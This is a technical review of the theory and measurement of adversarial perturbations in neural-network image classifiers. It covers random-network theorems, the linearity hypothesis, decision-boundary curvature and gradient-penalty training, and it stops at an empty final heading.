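A step of length 2 against the gradient takes the output from 0.7 to about −0.7. The step is 2 per cent as long as the input, and the gradient changes by only about 3 per cent of its length along the way. A random step would have to be about as long as the input to have the same effect. The gradient sign step also works, because the gradient barely changes whichever direction the step takes. The gradient's entries nearly follow a bell curve, so moving every entry of x by 0.0125 against the sign of the gradient there is enough to bring the output to zero.

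### The lemma and the theorem

A short lemma turns these estimates into a proof. Suppose we want to change the output by t. If f were linear, the step t∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖² would do it exactly. For any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, Bubeck and colleagues show that the error is at most

|t| × max ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + δ)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖, over all δ no longer than the step

The proof adds up the slope of f along the step. At every point, that slope differs from t by at most t times the relative change in the gradient. If the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its length, the output changes by between 0.9t and 1.1t. In the proof of the theorem, t is at least ten times the size of the original output, so this change is more than enough to flip the output's sign.

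The theorem for smooth activations assumes that ψ is not constant and that both ψ and its slope change at a bounded rate. Let γ be the probability of failure that we are willing to accept. There are constants C₁ to C₄, which depend only on ψ, such that if m ≥ C₁ log³(1/γ) and d ≥ C₂ log(m/γ) log(1/γ), then with probability at least 1 − γ

sign f(x + η∇f(x)) ≠ sign f(x)

The multiplier η has the opposite sign to f(x) and absolute value C₃√log(1/γ). The step is at most C₄√log(1/γ) long. The probability is over the random weights, for one fixed input.

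The theorem describes what happens as d grows, but its constants are too loose to guarantee anything at the size of a real photograph. For example, with d = 10,000, a million hidden units, γ = 0.01 and an activation whose slope changes at a rate of at most 1, the proof's upper bound on the change in the gradient is about 0.95 per unit of distance, while the gradient's length is at most about 1.

Experiments suggest that the behaviour appears at much smaller sizes. Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks of each size, tested each on 100 random inputs, and searched for the smallest multiplier that flips the sign. With one hidden layer, and with d and m both above 50, a multiplier below 20 always flipped it. This is limited evidence, because an input with 50 entries is only about 7 long, and a multiplier of 20 allows a step longer than that. Better evidence is that the average smallest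 multiplier stayed about the same as d grew, even though the inputs became longer.

### Three scales, and the trouble with ReLU

Bubeck and colleagues call distances comparable to √d macroscopic. At that scale, the surface of f may be very complicated. At shorter distances, which they call mesoscopic, f is essentially linear, and its sign flips well within this range.

ReLU adds a microscopic scale, which covers distances much shorter than 1. The argument from the Hessian fails for ReLU because the gradient jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off, however short the move. But few units switch during a useful step. When d = 10,000, a move of length 1 at right angles to x turns x by a hundredth of a radian, which switches about 0.3 per cent of the hidden units.

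Proving this for every direction at once is harder. Bubeck and colleagues bound the change in the gradient at the points of a fine grid around x, then extend the bound to the gaps between them. With a smooth activation, the gradient can change only slightly within a gap. With ReLU, they show that at most 4d units switch on or off between a grid point and the points very close to it. Together these units can change the gradient by about √(d/m), ignoring logarithms, which is small only if the hidden layer is much wider than the input.

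The ReLU theorem therefore requires m to be at least a constant times d log² d. It also has an upper limit, because a wider network needs a finer grid, which weakens the bound:

d / log d ≥ C log⁴ m × log(1/γ)

If every constant and log(1/γ) are set to 1, these conditions require at least 850,000 hidden units but allow at most about 300 when d = 10,000. No width satisfies both bounds until d exceeds two million.

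The 2021 proofs left open the cases of a ReLU network about as wide as its input and a network whose width grows exponentially with d. Bubeck and colleagues expected extremely wide networks to behave like the infinite-width limit, where f becomes a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of points jointly follow a bell curve.

### One direction for most inputs

In the ReLU case, the attacker does not even need the gradient at x. Bubeck and colleagues point out that their proof also works for a step along

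u = (1/√m) Σ aⱼwⱼ

which does not depend on x. To see why, split ReLU into a linear part and an even part: max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2. The linear parts of all the units add up to u·x/2, so every input shares the gradient component u/2. The even parts contribute a component that depends on x and is nearly perpendicular to u.

The vector u has a length of about 1, so moving a distance r along it changes the output by about r/2, compared with 0.71r along the gradient. This shared direction is at 45 degrees to the gradient, so it needs a step about 1.4 times as long to change the output by the same amount. Whether to move along u or −u still depends on the network's answer at x. If the activation has no linear part, as with |t|, u would be useless.

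### Deeper networks and other activations

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first result of this kind, but for many steps rather than one. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, they considered random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that a path following the gradient changes the sign of the network's output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, and that gradient descent does the same if its steps are small enough.

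Their argument does not require f to be nearly linear. A random matrix that maps a large space to a much smaller one can produce a change in any direction of the smaller space, even without the columns for inactive units. The gradient therefore never becomes short near x, so a path that follows it must bring the output to zero, even if the path bends.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that a single step is enough for any fixed number of layers. The widths may rise and fall from layer to layer, provided that none is exponentially larger than another. The narrowest layers are important in the proof, because a ball of inputs that passes through one can afterwards vary in only that many directions, so a smaller grid suffices. With ℓ hidden layers, the proof assumes that the narrowest has at least

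(Cℓ log d_max)²⁴⁰ˡ

units, where d_max is the largest width and the exponent is 240 times ℓ. For one hidden layer, C = 1 and d_max = 10,000, this is a number of more than 230 digits.

The depth must also stay fixed. Bartlett and colleagues show that at a large enough depth, polynomial in d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function. It gives nearly every input the same answer, so small changes cannot flip the answer.

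Montanari and Wu (2022) remove the limits on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. They also prove that one gradient step finds the perturbation, for networks with two or more layers and any width that grows with d. Their result covers the Gaussian processes of infinite width and many activations that are not smooth. For the most general activations, they prove that the probability of success tends to 1 but do not give a rate.

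They need f to be nearly linear only along the gradient, so they don't have to check a grid of directions. This is still difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as f. To handle this, they note that the weights determine which units are active at x only through the products wⱼ·x. Once these products are known, the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to x are still random and independent of them. The gradient is then a small multiple of x plus Gaussian noise, and a similar calculation gives the output after the step.

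Image classifiers are usually convolutional, and the first of the recent results for convolutional networks proves only that adversarial examples exist. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) applies concentration of measure to rotations instead of photographs. A convolutional network receives a short vector at each position of the picture, with one entry per channel. Rotating all these vectors in the same way gives an input that a random first layer treats, on average, exactly as it treats the original. The picture is therefore as typical as any of its rotated copies, and if a fair share of the copies receive each answer, almost every copy lies close to one with the opposite answer. The objection that photographs fill only a tiny part of the cube does not apply here, because the randomness is in the weights.

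Daniely proves this for ReLU networks of fixed depth and for networks of any depth with an activation such as the hyperbolic tangent. He gives no method for finding the perturbation. The distance depends on the number of channels, not the total number of pixel values. A colour photograph has three channels, too few for the bound to be useful.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a single gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the network's output with probability at least 0.95. This step is about as short as the best possible perturbation for a random linear function. They assume a fixed depth, a smooth activation, and a number of channels that does not grow much from one layer to the next. The number of channels in each layer, including the input, must also be at least a constant times the logarithm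 of the number of positions, which again makes the result hard to apply to raw photographs. They conjecture that the same holds for ReLU.

### What training can and cannot repair

A random network has not been trained, so its fragility cannot come from misleading patterns in the data or from overfitting. These theorems are consistent with the linear hypothesis about the cause of fragility, but training changes the weights and may also change the geometry. A random network's logit is no larger than the length of its gradient, whereas training is designed to make the logits of correct answers larger. Bartlett and colleagues do not settle whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

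The network remains fragile if training moves its weights only slightly. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, studied a setting common in deep-learning theory, in which a very wide ReLU network fits its data while every weight vector stays close to its starting point. In the units used above, each wⱼ may move by at most C₀/√(md). Together, these moves can change the logit by as much as C₀. Their direct effect on the gradient is at most C₀/√d, and the few units that switch on or off add little. With C₀ = 5 and d = 10,000, training can therefore change the logit by 5 but the gradient by only about 0.05. Because the gradient stays close to that of the initial random network, one step of about 7, against an input length of 100, still removes a logit of 5.

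The proof covers all weights within the allowed distance at once, so it holds whichever algorithm chose them. Even adversarial training cannot make the network robust unless it moves the weights further. In experiments, Wang and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move further from initialisation.

Some of the initial randomness can also remain after longer training. Without weight decay, each update changes a first-layer weight vector by a combination of the training images. If all the images lie in a subspace, the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to it therefore never change, and a perturbation perpendicular to every image can change the network's output through these parts. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies this setting, and Daniely lists the paper among the existence results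 for trained networks.

In some problems, training removes the initial fragility completely. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, trained networks with squared units to predict a quadratic function of random inputs, with unlimited data. They measured sensitivity by the average squared length of the gradient, divided by that of the true function. After full training, a network with at least as many hidden units as inputs has a ratio of 1, so it is exactly as sensitive as the function it has learned. A narrower network can be less sensitive, but its relative test error rises by as much as the ratio falls. When they approximated training as a small departure from the initial weights, the network could keep the sensitivity of those random weights. This is a regression problem with an unusual activation, so the result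 proves only that training can change the geometry, not that it usually does in image classifiers.

### Fragility that training creates

Training can also produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, consider two-layer ReLU networks and nearly perpendicular training points of length √d. A robust network for such data is easy to build by giving each training point its own hidden unit, with a negative constant that keeps the unit off at all the other points. Only a change to the input comparable in length to √d can then flip the network's answer.

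Gradient descent tends towards a different solution. Earlier work had shown that, once such a network classifies every training point correctly, training with very small steps leads towards weights that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the size of the weights while keeping a margin of at least 1 on every training point. Solving this problem maximises the L2 distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point for a linear classifier, but not necessarily for a two-layer network.

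Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with d perpendicular points, half in each class. The robust network uses the weights 2xⱼ/d and the constant −1. A second network uses the weights xⱼ/d and no constant. It gives each training point the same output as the robust network but has smaller weights, so it is better by the margin criterion. However, each point in this network lies exactly at the threshold where every other point's unit switches on. With d = 10,000, adding a small amount of every point from the opposite class turns on thousands of units at once, and a move of 2.8 changes the second network's answer. The robust network's answer stays the same for any move shorter than 50.

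An attacker who follows the gradient might miss this direction. Most software sets the slope of ReLU to zero at the switching point, so the computed gradient at a training point includes only that point's own unit. A step along this gradient would have to be 100 long to bring the output to zero. The example depends on the other units being exactly at their switching points, but it shows that there can be a short harmful change that one gradient step would not find.

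In the general theorem, the perturbation is a multiple of

Σ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the training points

where yᵢ is +1 or −1. With one sign for each class, the same vector flips the network's answer on every training point. It depends only on the data, so it works for every network that this kind of training can lead to, whatever its width or initial weights. If the number of points is proportional to d and the points are almost perpendicular, a constant length is enough. This is a proof that a perturbation exists, together with a formula for it, and not a proof that a gradient step finds it.

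The theorem covers only small training sets, because random points are never exactly perpendicular. At d = 10,000, the condition holds for only about a dozen of them. An extension applies to any number of points, as long as those with the smallest margin satisfy the condition. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues trained on as many as d^1.5 points. At least 92 per cent of the points had a margin within a tenth of the smallest, and a single vector much shorter than √d flipped the network's answer on all of these. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

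The labels in those experiments were random, so the networks could only memorise them. The theorem also covers only training points, and it excludes data in which many points resemble each other, unless those points lie away from the margin. Vardi and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier on training points than on new ones, so a failure on training points would be more serious.

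## Trained networks measured along the line from an image to its altered copy

The proofs for random weights do not cover networks whose weights have moved far during training, so researchers have to measure the shape of the surface in those networks. An obvious place to do so is along the straight line from an image to its copy after a gradient sign step. If the logits are close to linear along that line, the gradient at the original image predicts them well all the way to the altered copy.

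A ReLU network's logits consist of linear pieces joined at creases, so they can be described exactly along such a line. Their gradients are constant within each piece and can jump only at a crease, where some unit's input passes zero and the unit switches on or off.

### Finding every crease on a line

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm called ExactLine that finds every crease on a line. It begins with the first layer. As we move along the line at a steady speed, the input of each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate. If that input is a at the start and b at the end, and the two have opposite signs, it passes zero at a fraction

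a / (a − b)

of the way along. Sorting these fractions cuts the line into stretches on which no first-layer unit switches. Within each stretch, the inputs of the second layer also change at a constant rate, so the algorithm repeats the calculation there, and so on up to the last layer.

Their illustration is a network with two units that assesses loan applicants by age and by income in thousands of dollars:

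unit 1 = max(0, −1.7 × age + income + 3)

unit 2 = max(0, 2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

On the line from a 20-year-old who earns 30 to a 30-year-old who earns 50, the input of unit 1 rises from −1 to 2 and passes zero a third of the way along. The input of unit 2 falls from 4 to −2 and passes zero at two thirds. These two creases divide the line into three pieces. We can see how the creases affect a prediction made from the starting slope by adding a final layer that subtracts unit 2 from unit 1.

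| Part of the line | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Slope of the output | Rise in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | off | on | 6 | 2 |
| Middle third | on | on | 9 | 3 |
| Last third | on | off | 3 | 1 |

Each slope is given as the rise it would produce over the whole length of the line. The starting slope predicts a rise of 6, and the output rises by 6, from −4 to 2, even though its slope changes by half at the first crease and by two thirds at the second. The exact agreement is a coincidence, but it shows that the prediction can be accurate even when the line crosses creases.

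In the worst case, the number of pieces on a line grows as the number of units per layer raised to the power of the number of layers. In practice, most units never switch between on and off along a given line, and ExactLine often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. On large ImageNet networks it takes over an hour, mainly because of layers that pick the largest of several values. Checking the network at evenly spaced points takes less computation but can miss narrow stretches. Sotoudeh and Thakur found one in a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, where sampling had missed a stretch of "strong left" inside a region of "weak left".

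On three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, lines from an all-black image to a test photograph had about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces on average.

### Creases on the way to an altered image

Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested the linear hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues, which they took to mean that an image and its altered copy lie on the same piece. They used images whose label changed after a gradient sign step, and divided the number of pieces on each line by the line's length. The network labelled the altered copy of one bird photograph "cat". The line from the photograph to that copy had 213 pieces per unit of distance, while the line to a copy with a random change of the same size had 129. The image and its altered copy are therefore many pieces apart.

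The table shows how many times more densely the pieces lie along the gradient sign direction than along a random one. The figures are medians over the lines tested. DiffAI is a training method that computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs for a region around each image and trains on the worst case those limits allow.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 1.78 |
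| DiffAI | 0.98 | 1.67 |
| Adversarial, with multi-step ascent | 1.22 | 1.84 |

The excess is clear on CIFAR-10, where three quarters of the ratios for ordinary networks were at least 1.60, but less so on MNIST, where about a quarter were below 1. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that adversarial images lie in "unusually non-linear directions" of the network.

The sign step may cross more creases than random noise of the same length because it moves many units' inputs further. A unit switches when its input passes zero, so larger changes in the inputs should switch more units. The sign step moves the output much further than the noise does, so it presumably moves many units' inputs further too. This would produce the excess even if each crease made little difference to the slope. The excess is also about as large in the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks as in the ordinary ones, so it can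 hardly explain why the ordinary networks are fragile.

The total number of pieces differs more between training methods. Along gradient sign lines on CIFAR-10, pieces were 3.4 times as dense in ordinary networks as in DiffAI networks at the median, and nearly five times as dense on the top quarter of lines. Compared with networks given multi-step adversarial training, pieces in ordinary networks were only about 1.5 times as dense at the median. On MNIST, the adversarially trained networks had slightly more pieces than the ordinary ones, so a robust network does not always have fewer pieces.

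Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, and a reviewer raised the same gap in the comments NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper. DiffAI training favors fewer pieces for a separate reason. Its guaranteed limits tend to be loosest when units might switch within the region, so training on them rewards units that stay on or stay off near the images.

The number of linear pieces is a poor measure of how far a function is from linear, because it doesn't reflect how sharply the function bends at each crease. By the earlier estimates for random weights, a step of length 1 in a network with 10,000 inputs and a million hidden units crosses about 3,000 creases but changes the gradient by only about 8 per cent of its length.

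### Three meanings of "linear"

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the argument would still hold without the same-piece assumption if the gradient stayed roughly constant across the pieces. So they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece along the line, weighting each piece by its size. The difference averaged more than 250 per cent over all images, which they took as further evidence against the linear hypothesis.

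If this figure means what it appears to, the gradient does not stay nearly constant in these networks. A gradient that differs from the starting gradient by 250 per cent of the starting gradient's length must be at least 1.5 times as long. However, some of this growth may come from the softmax. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the starting gradient as the one FGSM uses, which is the gradient of the loss. If they used the loss throughout, the gradient could change this much even in a network with exactly linear logits. In the worked example with a logit gap of 10, the gradient of the loss is about 11,000 times as long halfway along the step as at the start, a difference of over a million per cent. A few confidently classified images could then account for most of the average.

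Even for the logits, a large change in the gradient does not imply that the step fails. Let F be the rival class's logit minus the correct class's logit, so that the network chooses the rival over the correct class once F is above zero. Adding up the rise of F over the pieces of the line gives

F(x + δ) − F(x) = Σ fⱼ (∇Fⱼ·δ), summed over the pieces j

where fⱼ is the fraction of the line that lies in piece j and ∇Fⱼ is the gradient of F there. If the product ∇Fⱼ·δ is positive in every piece, F rises all the way to the altered copy, however much the gradients differ in other respects. For an L2 step, δ points along the starting gradient, so this condition says that the starting gradient has a positive dot product with every later one.

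The prediction changes if the total rise exceeds the original logit gap. If the starting slope predicts a rise of five times the gap, the step succeeds when the average slope along the line is more than a fifth of the starting slope. The slope can be negative at some points, as long as the average stays high enough.

The size of the change in the gradient does not by itself determine whether a step keeps raising F. If the gradient at the start is the three-pixel g = (3, −1, 0.5), then two possible gradients later on the line, (−1, −7, 5) and (7, 5, −4), each differ from g by 265 per cent of g's length. The sign step is ε(1, −1, 1), and its slope at the start is 4.5ε. Where the gradient is (−1, −7, 5), the slope is 11ε, so the step works better than predicted, although the first pixel's derivative has changed sign. Where the gradient is (7, 5, −4), the slope is −2ε and F is falling. The dot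 product of (7, 5, −4) with g is still positive, so an L2 step would be raising F at a place with this gradient, but the sign step raises F only where the gradient has a positive dot product with the signs of g.

The measurements refute the claim that the network is exactly linear over the step and, subject to the doubt about the softmax, the claim that its gradient stays nearly constant. They cannot test the weaker claim that the slope along the step is positive on average, because every line in this experiment ended at an image with a new label. With that label as the rival, the average slope of F must have been large enough to close the gap on every line. Finding out how often the weaker claim holds would require including the images on which the step failed.

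Goodfellow and colleagues probably did not mean exact linearity, since their own plot of the logits showed bends. In lecture slides, Goodfellow (2016) described modern networks as "very piecewise linear" and their responses as nearly linear in practice. If the 250 per cent figure applies to the logits, it counts against "nearly linear". A weaker hypothesis, that the average slope is positive, would still fit the evidence but explain much less, because many strongly curved functions also keep rising along their starting gradient. The argument that many small effects add up still holds, since it requires only that most pixels' contributions keep their sign over most of the step.

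Some later work relies on the stronger assumption. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, consider a defender who adds a small change to every image without seeing it first. They prove that the L2 gradient step is the best reply to any such defence if the boundary is flat within 2ε of each image. They argue that this assumption is reasonable for ReLU networks because the places where flat parts of the boundary meet have no volume. But the assumption rules out every image within 2ε of a bend, and the regions around the bends do have volume. In a network with hundreds of pieces per unit of distance, these regions could include most images. Pal and Vidal also evaluate each attack using the tangent plane at the original image, so their proof does not test whether the network follows that plane.

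*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses FGSM only to find a point on the far side of the boundary, which gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. This limit holds however curved the network's function is, but it is loose if the step goes in a poor direction. According to the paper, the limits should be tighter for ReLU networks because a straight step suits a piecewise linear function. FGSM was much less effective far from the training data, where the gradients nearly vanished.

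### Slices through the boundary

Measuring along a line shows only where the prediction changes. To see the shape of the boundary around that point, David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow drew two-dimensional slices through the space of CIFAR-10 images. *DeepAdversaries* (2021), a study of networks that classify galaxies, explains the method. The horizontal axis is the adversarial direction, the vertical axis is a direction perpendicular to it, and the colour of each point shows the predicted class. The slices often look like stained glass, so people call them church window plots.

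In the slices around CIFAR-10 images, the boundary looks nearly straight. This fits the idea that adversarial images fill broad regions on the far side of a boundary. It is also compatible with the many creases ExactLine finds, because a boundary made of many short segments looks straight if the bends between them are small or tend to cancel.

A straight line in such a slice is still weak evidence that the whole boundary is flat, because the slice shows only two of 3,072 dimensions. If the second axis is random, it probably misses the few directions in which the boundary curves most. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) compared curvature in different sets of directions around CIFAR-10 images. The boundary curved notably more within directions chosen because they lead to a nearby part of the boundary than within random ones.

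*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) drew slices for larger networks. The horizontal axis was the gradient of one network, VGG-16, and the vertical axis was a random direction perpendicular to it. The paper used the same two directions for every network to compare their boundaries. It also found that the gradients of different networks at the same image are almost perpendicular, which counts against the idea that all these networks resemble one linear classifier.

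A step along one network's gradient can still fool a second network when their gradients are almost perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.05 between the gradients would be nearly twenty times as large. If the second network's logits were linear, a step along the first network's gradient would change them by a twentieth as much as the best step of the same length. This would fool the second network if the best step changed the logits by more than twenty times the amount needed to change its answer.

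### Perpendicular directions that also fool the network

The same reasoning gives the number of different directions an attacker could use. Suppose that the loss is linear near an image, that the budget limits the L2 norm, and that a rise of γ is enough to change the prediction. The best step raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. A step of length ε in another direction v, where v has length 1, raises it by ε‖g‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between v and g. This is enough if the cosine is at least

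α = γ / (ε‖g‖₂)

If the best step gains five times what is needed, α is 0.2, which allows any direction within about 78 degrees of the gradient.

If k directions are all perpendicular to each other, the squares of their cosines with g add up to at most 1, by Pythagoras's theorem. If each cosine is at least α, then kα² is at most 1, so k is at most 1/α². When the best step gains five times what is needed, α is 0.2, so there can be up to 25 such directions. An attacker can reach this limit by choosing 25 perpendicular directions whose sum points along g, which gives each a cosine of exactly 0.2.

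In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues proved this result and used it to search for such directions in trained networks. When they did not know how much the loss had to rise to change the label, they tried several values and kept the one that produced the most successful directions. They altered MNIST digits by an L2 distance of up to 5 and counted only directions that fooled the network itself, not its linear approximation.

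| Networks | Directions that fool the first network | Directions that also fool the second |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |

These are averages per image. The most vulnerable digits had more than 200 directions in the fully connected network. The paper's abstract gives the smaller count of about 25 for that pair of networks, which matches the example above only by coincidence.

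Random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by the directions also fooled the first fully connected network 99 per cent of the time and the second 89 per cent. The linear model predicts this for combinations of the directions with positive coefficients. Scaled back to the same length, such a combination has a cosine with g of at least α, because the parts along g add up while the perpendicular parts partly cancel. Reversing a direction would lower the loss, so under the linear model the harmful changes form a cone around the gradient and do not fill the whole space.

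A budget of 5 is large for MNIST, about the length of a full sign step with ε = 0.18. For a logistic regression model, the boundary was only about 4 away toward the nearest test image of a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues also measured distances along an adversarial direction in a fully connected network, where the boundary was 1.64 away on average. A linear function with its boundary at that distance would allow (5/1.64)², or about nine, perpendicular directions.

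The measured average of 44 could still be consistent with linearity, partly because the two measurements used different networks. The count also rises steeply near the boundary. An image at a distance of 0.5 would have 100 directions, so a few very fragile digits can raise the average a lot. The boundary might also curve towards the image, and these averages cannot separate the effect of curvature from that of fragile digits in the gap between 9 and 44.

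The distances also help explain why adversarial images transfer between networks. Along the same adversarial direction, the boundaries of two fully connected networks were only 0.32 apart on average. A step of length 5 goes far past the first boundary, so it usually crosses the second one too. Tramèr and colleagues also found boundaries close together in directions that were not chosen to fool a network, both random directions and those towards genuine images from another class.

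They left the matching construction for L-infinity budgets as an open problem. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) later counted perpendicular adversarial directions under such budgets for the ImageNet network Inception v3, using 500 correctly classified photographs and stopping at 100 per photograph. It found more than 50 directions for 30 per cent of the photographs. If the loss were linear with derivatives of equal size, the bound 1/α² would also apply here, and 50 directions would require a sign step that raises the loss by about seven times the amount needed.

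### The boundary in 50 directions

Paiton and colleagues used a search that tests linearity better. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they looked for the shortest L2 change that alters the prediction, then repeatedly looked for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly, with most of the growth in the first few directions. In ordinarily trained networks, even the changes along the fiftieth direction were hard to see.

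With a linear function and two classes, this search would end after one direction, because the shortest change lies along the gradient and moving at right angles to the gradient leaves the function's value unchanged. With ten classes, a linear classifier could change its answer for each image to any of at most nine others, so the search could find at most nine directions, apart from the effects of clipping the pixels. Finding 50 directions in succession therefore implies that the boundaries bend appreciably at distances where the changes are still hard to see. The limit for linear classifiers does not apply to the directions of Tramèr and colleagues, because each of those points only partly along the gradient.

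Paiton and colleagues take their results as evidence against the view that adversarial images are isolated. They also sampled 100 random directions within the space spanned by their 50 directions, and found that the boundary was usually only a little further away than along the original 50, though in a few cases it was much further. These distances exclude directions in which the image would go outside the valid pixel range before reaching the boundary. For ordinary networks, as few as 40 per cent of the sampled directions remained, so the boundary may be far away in many of the others. The results did not depend much on the architecture, and adversarial training made the boundary both flatter and more distant. Paiton and colleagues leave a larger comparison, especially of networks with ReLU units, to future work.

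## Networks trained to have a flatter loss surface around each image

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training made the decision boundary flatter and more distant. The two changes may be connected, because a loss that curves upwards reaches a given level after a smaller step than its slope at the image predicts. Researchers have tested this connection by training networks directly for a flatter loss and then attacking them.

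### Slope, curvature and distance

By the second-order Taylor expansion, a step of length r in a fixed direction raises the loss by about

sr + ½νr²

where s is the slope at the image and ν the curvature in that direction. If the prediction changes once the loss has risen by c, the distance to the boundary is

r = (s/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/s²) − 1)

With a slope of 1 and a threshold of 1, the distance is 1 on a flat surface and 0.36 at a curvature of 10. The table also gives the distance for two gentler slopes at the same threshold.

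| Slope at the image | No curvature | Curvature 1 | Curvature 10 | Curvature 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.32 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 0 | no limit | 1.41 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

When the loss surface has no curvature, making its slope ten times gentler moves the boundary ten times as far away. At a curvature of 10, the same change moves the boundary only from 0.36 to 0.44, and reducing the slope to zero moves it barely any further.

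Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extend the calculation to all directions, for a classifier with two classes and an L2 budget. If ν is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and u is a unit eigenvector for it, the distance to the boundary is at least the r given by s = ‖g‖₂, since no direction has a steeper slope than ‖g‖₂ or a higher curvature than ν. The distance is at most the r given by s = |g·u|, because a step of that length along u or −u reaches the threshold. With ‖g‖₂ = 1, c = 1 and ν = 10, the lower limit is 0.36 and the upper limit is at most 0.45, whatever the angle between g and u.

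The bounds hold only if the curvature stays the same along the step, which is a poor assumption for confidently classified images. In the worked example with exactly linear logits and a logit gap of 10, the loss has almost no slope or curvature at the image, so the quadratic model puts the boundary about 17 times too far away.

### Penalising the slope alone

The simplest way to flatten the surface is to add the size of the input gradient to the training loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimise

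ℓ(x, y) + λ‖g‖₂²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun had introduced this kind of training in 1992 as "double backpropagation". Ross and Doshi-Velez applied it to small convolutional networks for MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers and printed letters. They chose the λ that worked best against sign-step images made to fool other networks, as long as the network kept at least 97 per cent of its usual accuracy on clean images.

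The penalised networks held up well against images made to fool other networks. At large ε they generally did better than networks trained on sign-step images. But they appeared vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients, and the resulting images fooled all the other networks equally well. For the house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against direct attacks.

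The same experiments included defensively distilled networks. On the digits and letters, their gradients rounded to zero, so the sign step left the images unchanged. Adversarial images made against other networks fooled the distilled networks at least as often as they fooled undefended ones. The distilled networks resemble the case in the bottom row of the table, where the slope is zero but the loss still reaches the threshold a short distance away.

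A slope penalty should work best at small budgets, where curvature matters less. This may be why it did about as well as multi-step adversarial training when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested both with a budget of only about 1.3 grey levels.

### A few curved directions among thousands

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how adversarial training changes curvature. They trained a ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10, then trained it for another 20 passes on adversarial images. Starting from a trained network let them attribute the changes to the adversarial images. Before and after the extra training, they computed the 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian at each of 100 test images, sorted them by size, and averaged those of the same rank across images. Before the extra training, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero. Afterwards, the large ones were much smaller. The same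 happened on images of house numbers.

Because the boundary curves in only a few directions, slices through it near a single image can look strongly curved or flat, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues show in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020).

The gradient points partly along the direction in which the loss curves most. Over 1,000 test images, the average cosine between these directions was 0.43 before the adversarial training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The loss is therefore likely to curve strongly along the gradient.

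The softmax may account for much of this pattern. If the logits are exactly linear in the pixels, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where J is the Jacobian of the logits and diag(p) is a matrix with the class probabilities on its diagonal. With ten classes, the matrix in brackets has rank 9, so at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues can differ from zero. With two classes only one can, and it belongs to exactly the direction of the gradient. A network with linear logits would thus also have a few curved directions and a gradient that leans towards the most curved one. The rise from 0.43 to 0.90 could mean that adversarial training removed curvature from the logits and left mainly the softmax's, but the measurements do not separate the two.

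The extra training also changed how much an attacker gains from taking more steps. The table gives the accuracy of both networks with a budget of four grey levels.

| Attack | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient sign step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, since the more robust network is also "easier to fool", meaning that one attack step is nearly as effective as twenty. On a flatter surface, the gradient at the original image is still a good approximation of the gradient at the edge of the budget.

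### Training against curvature

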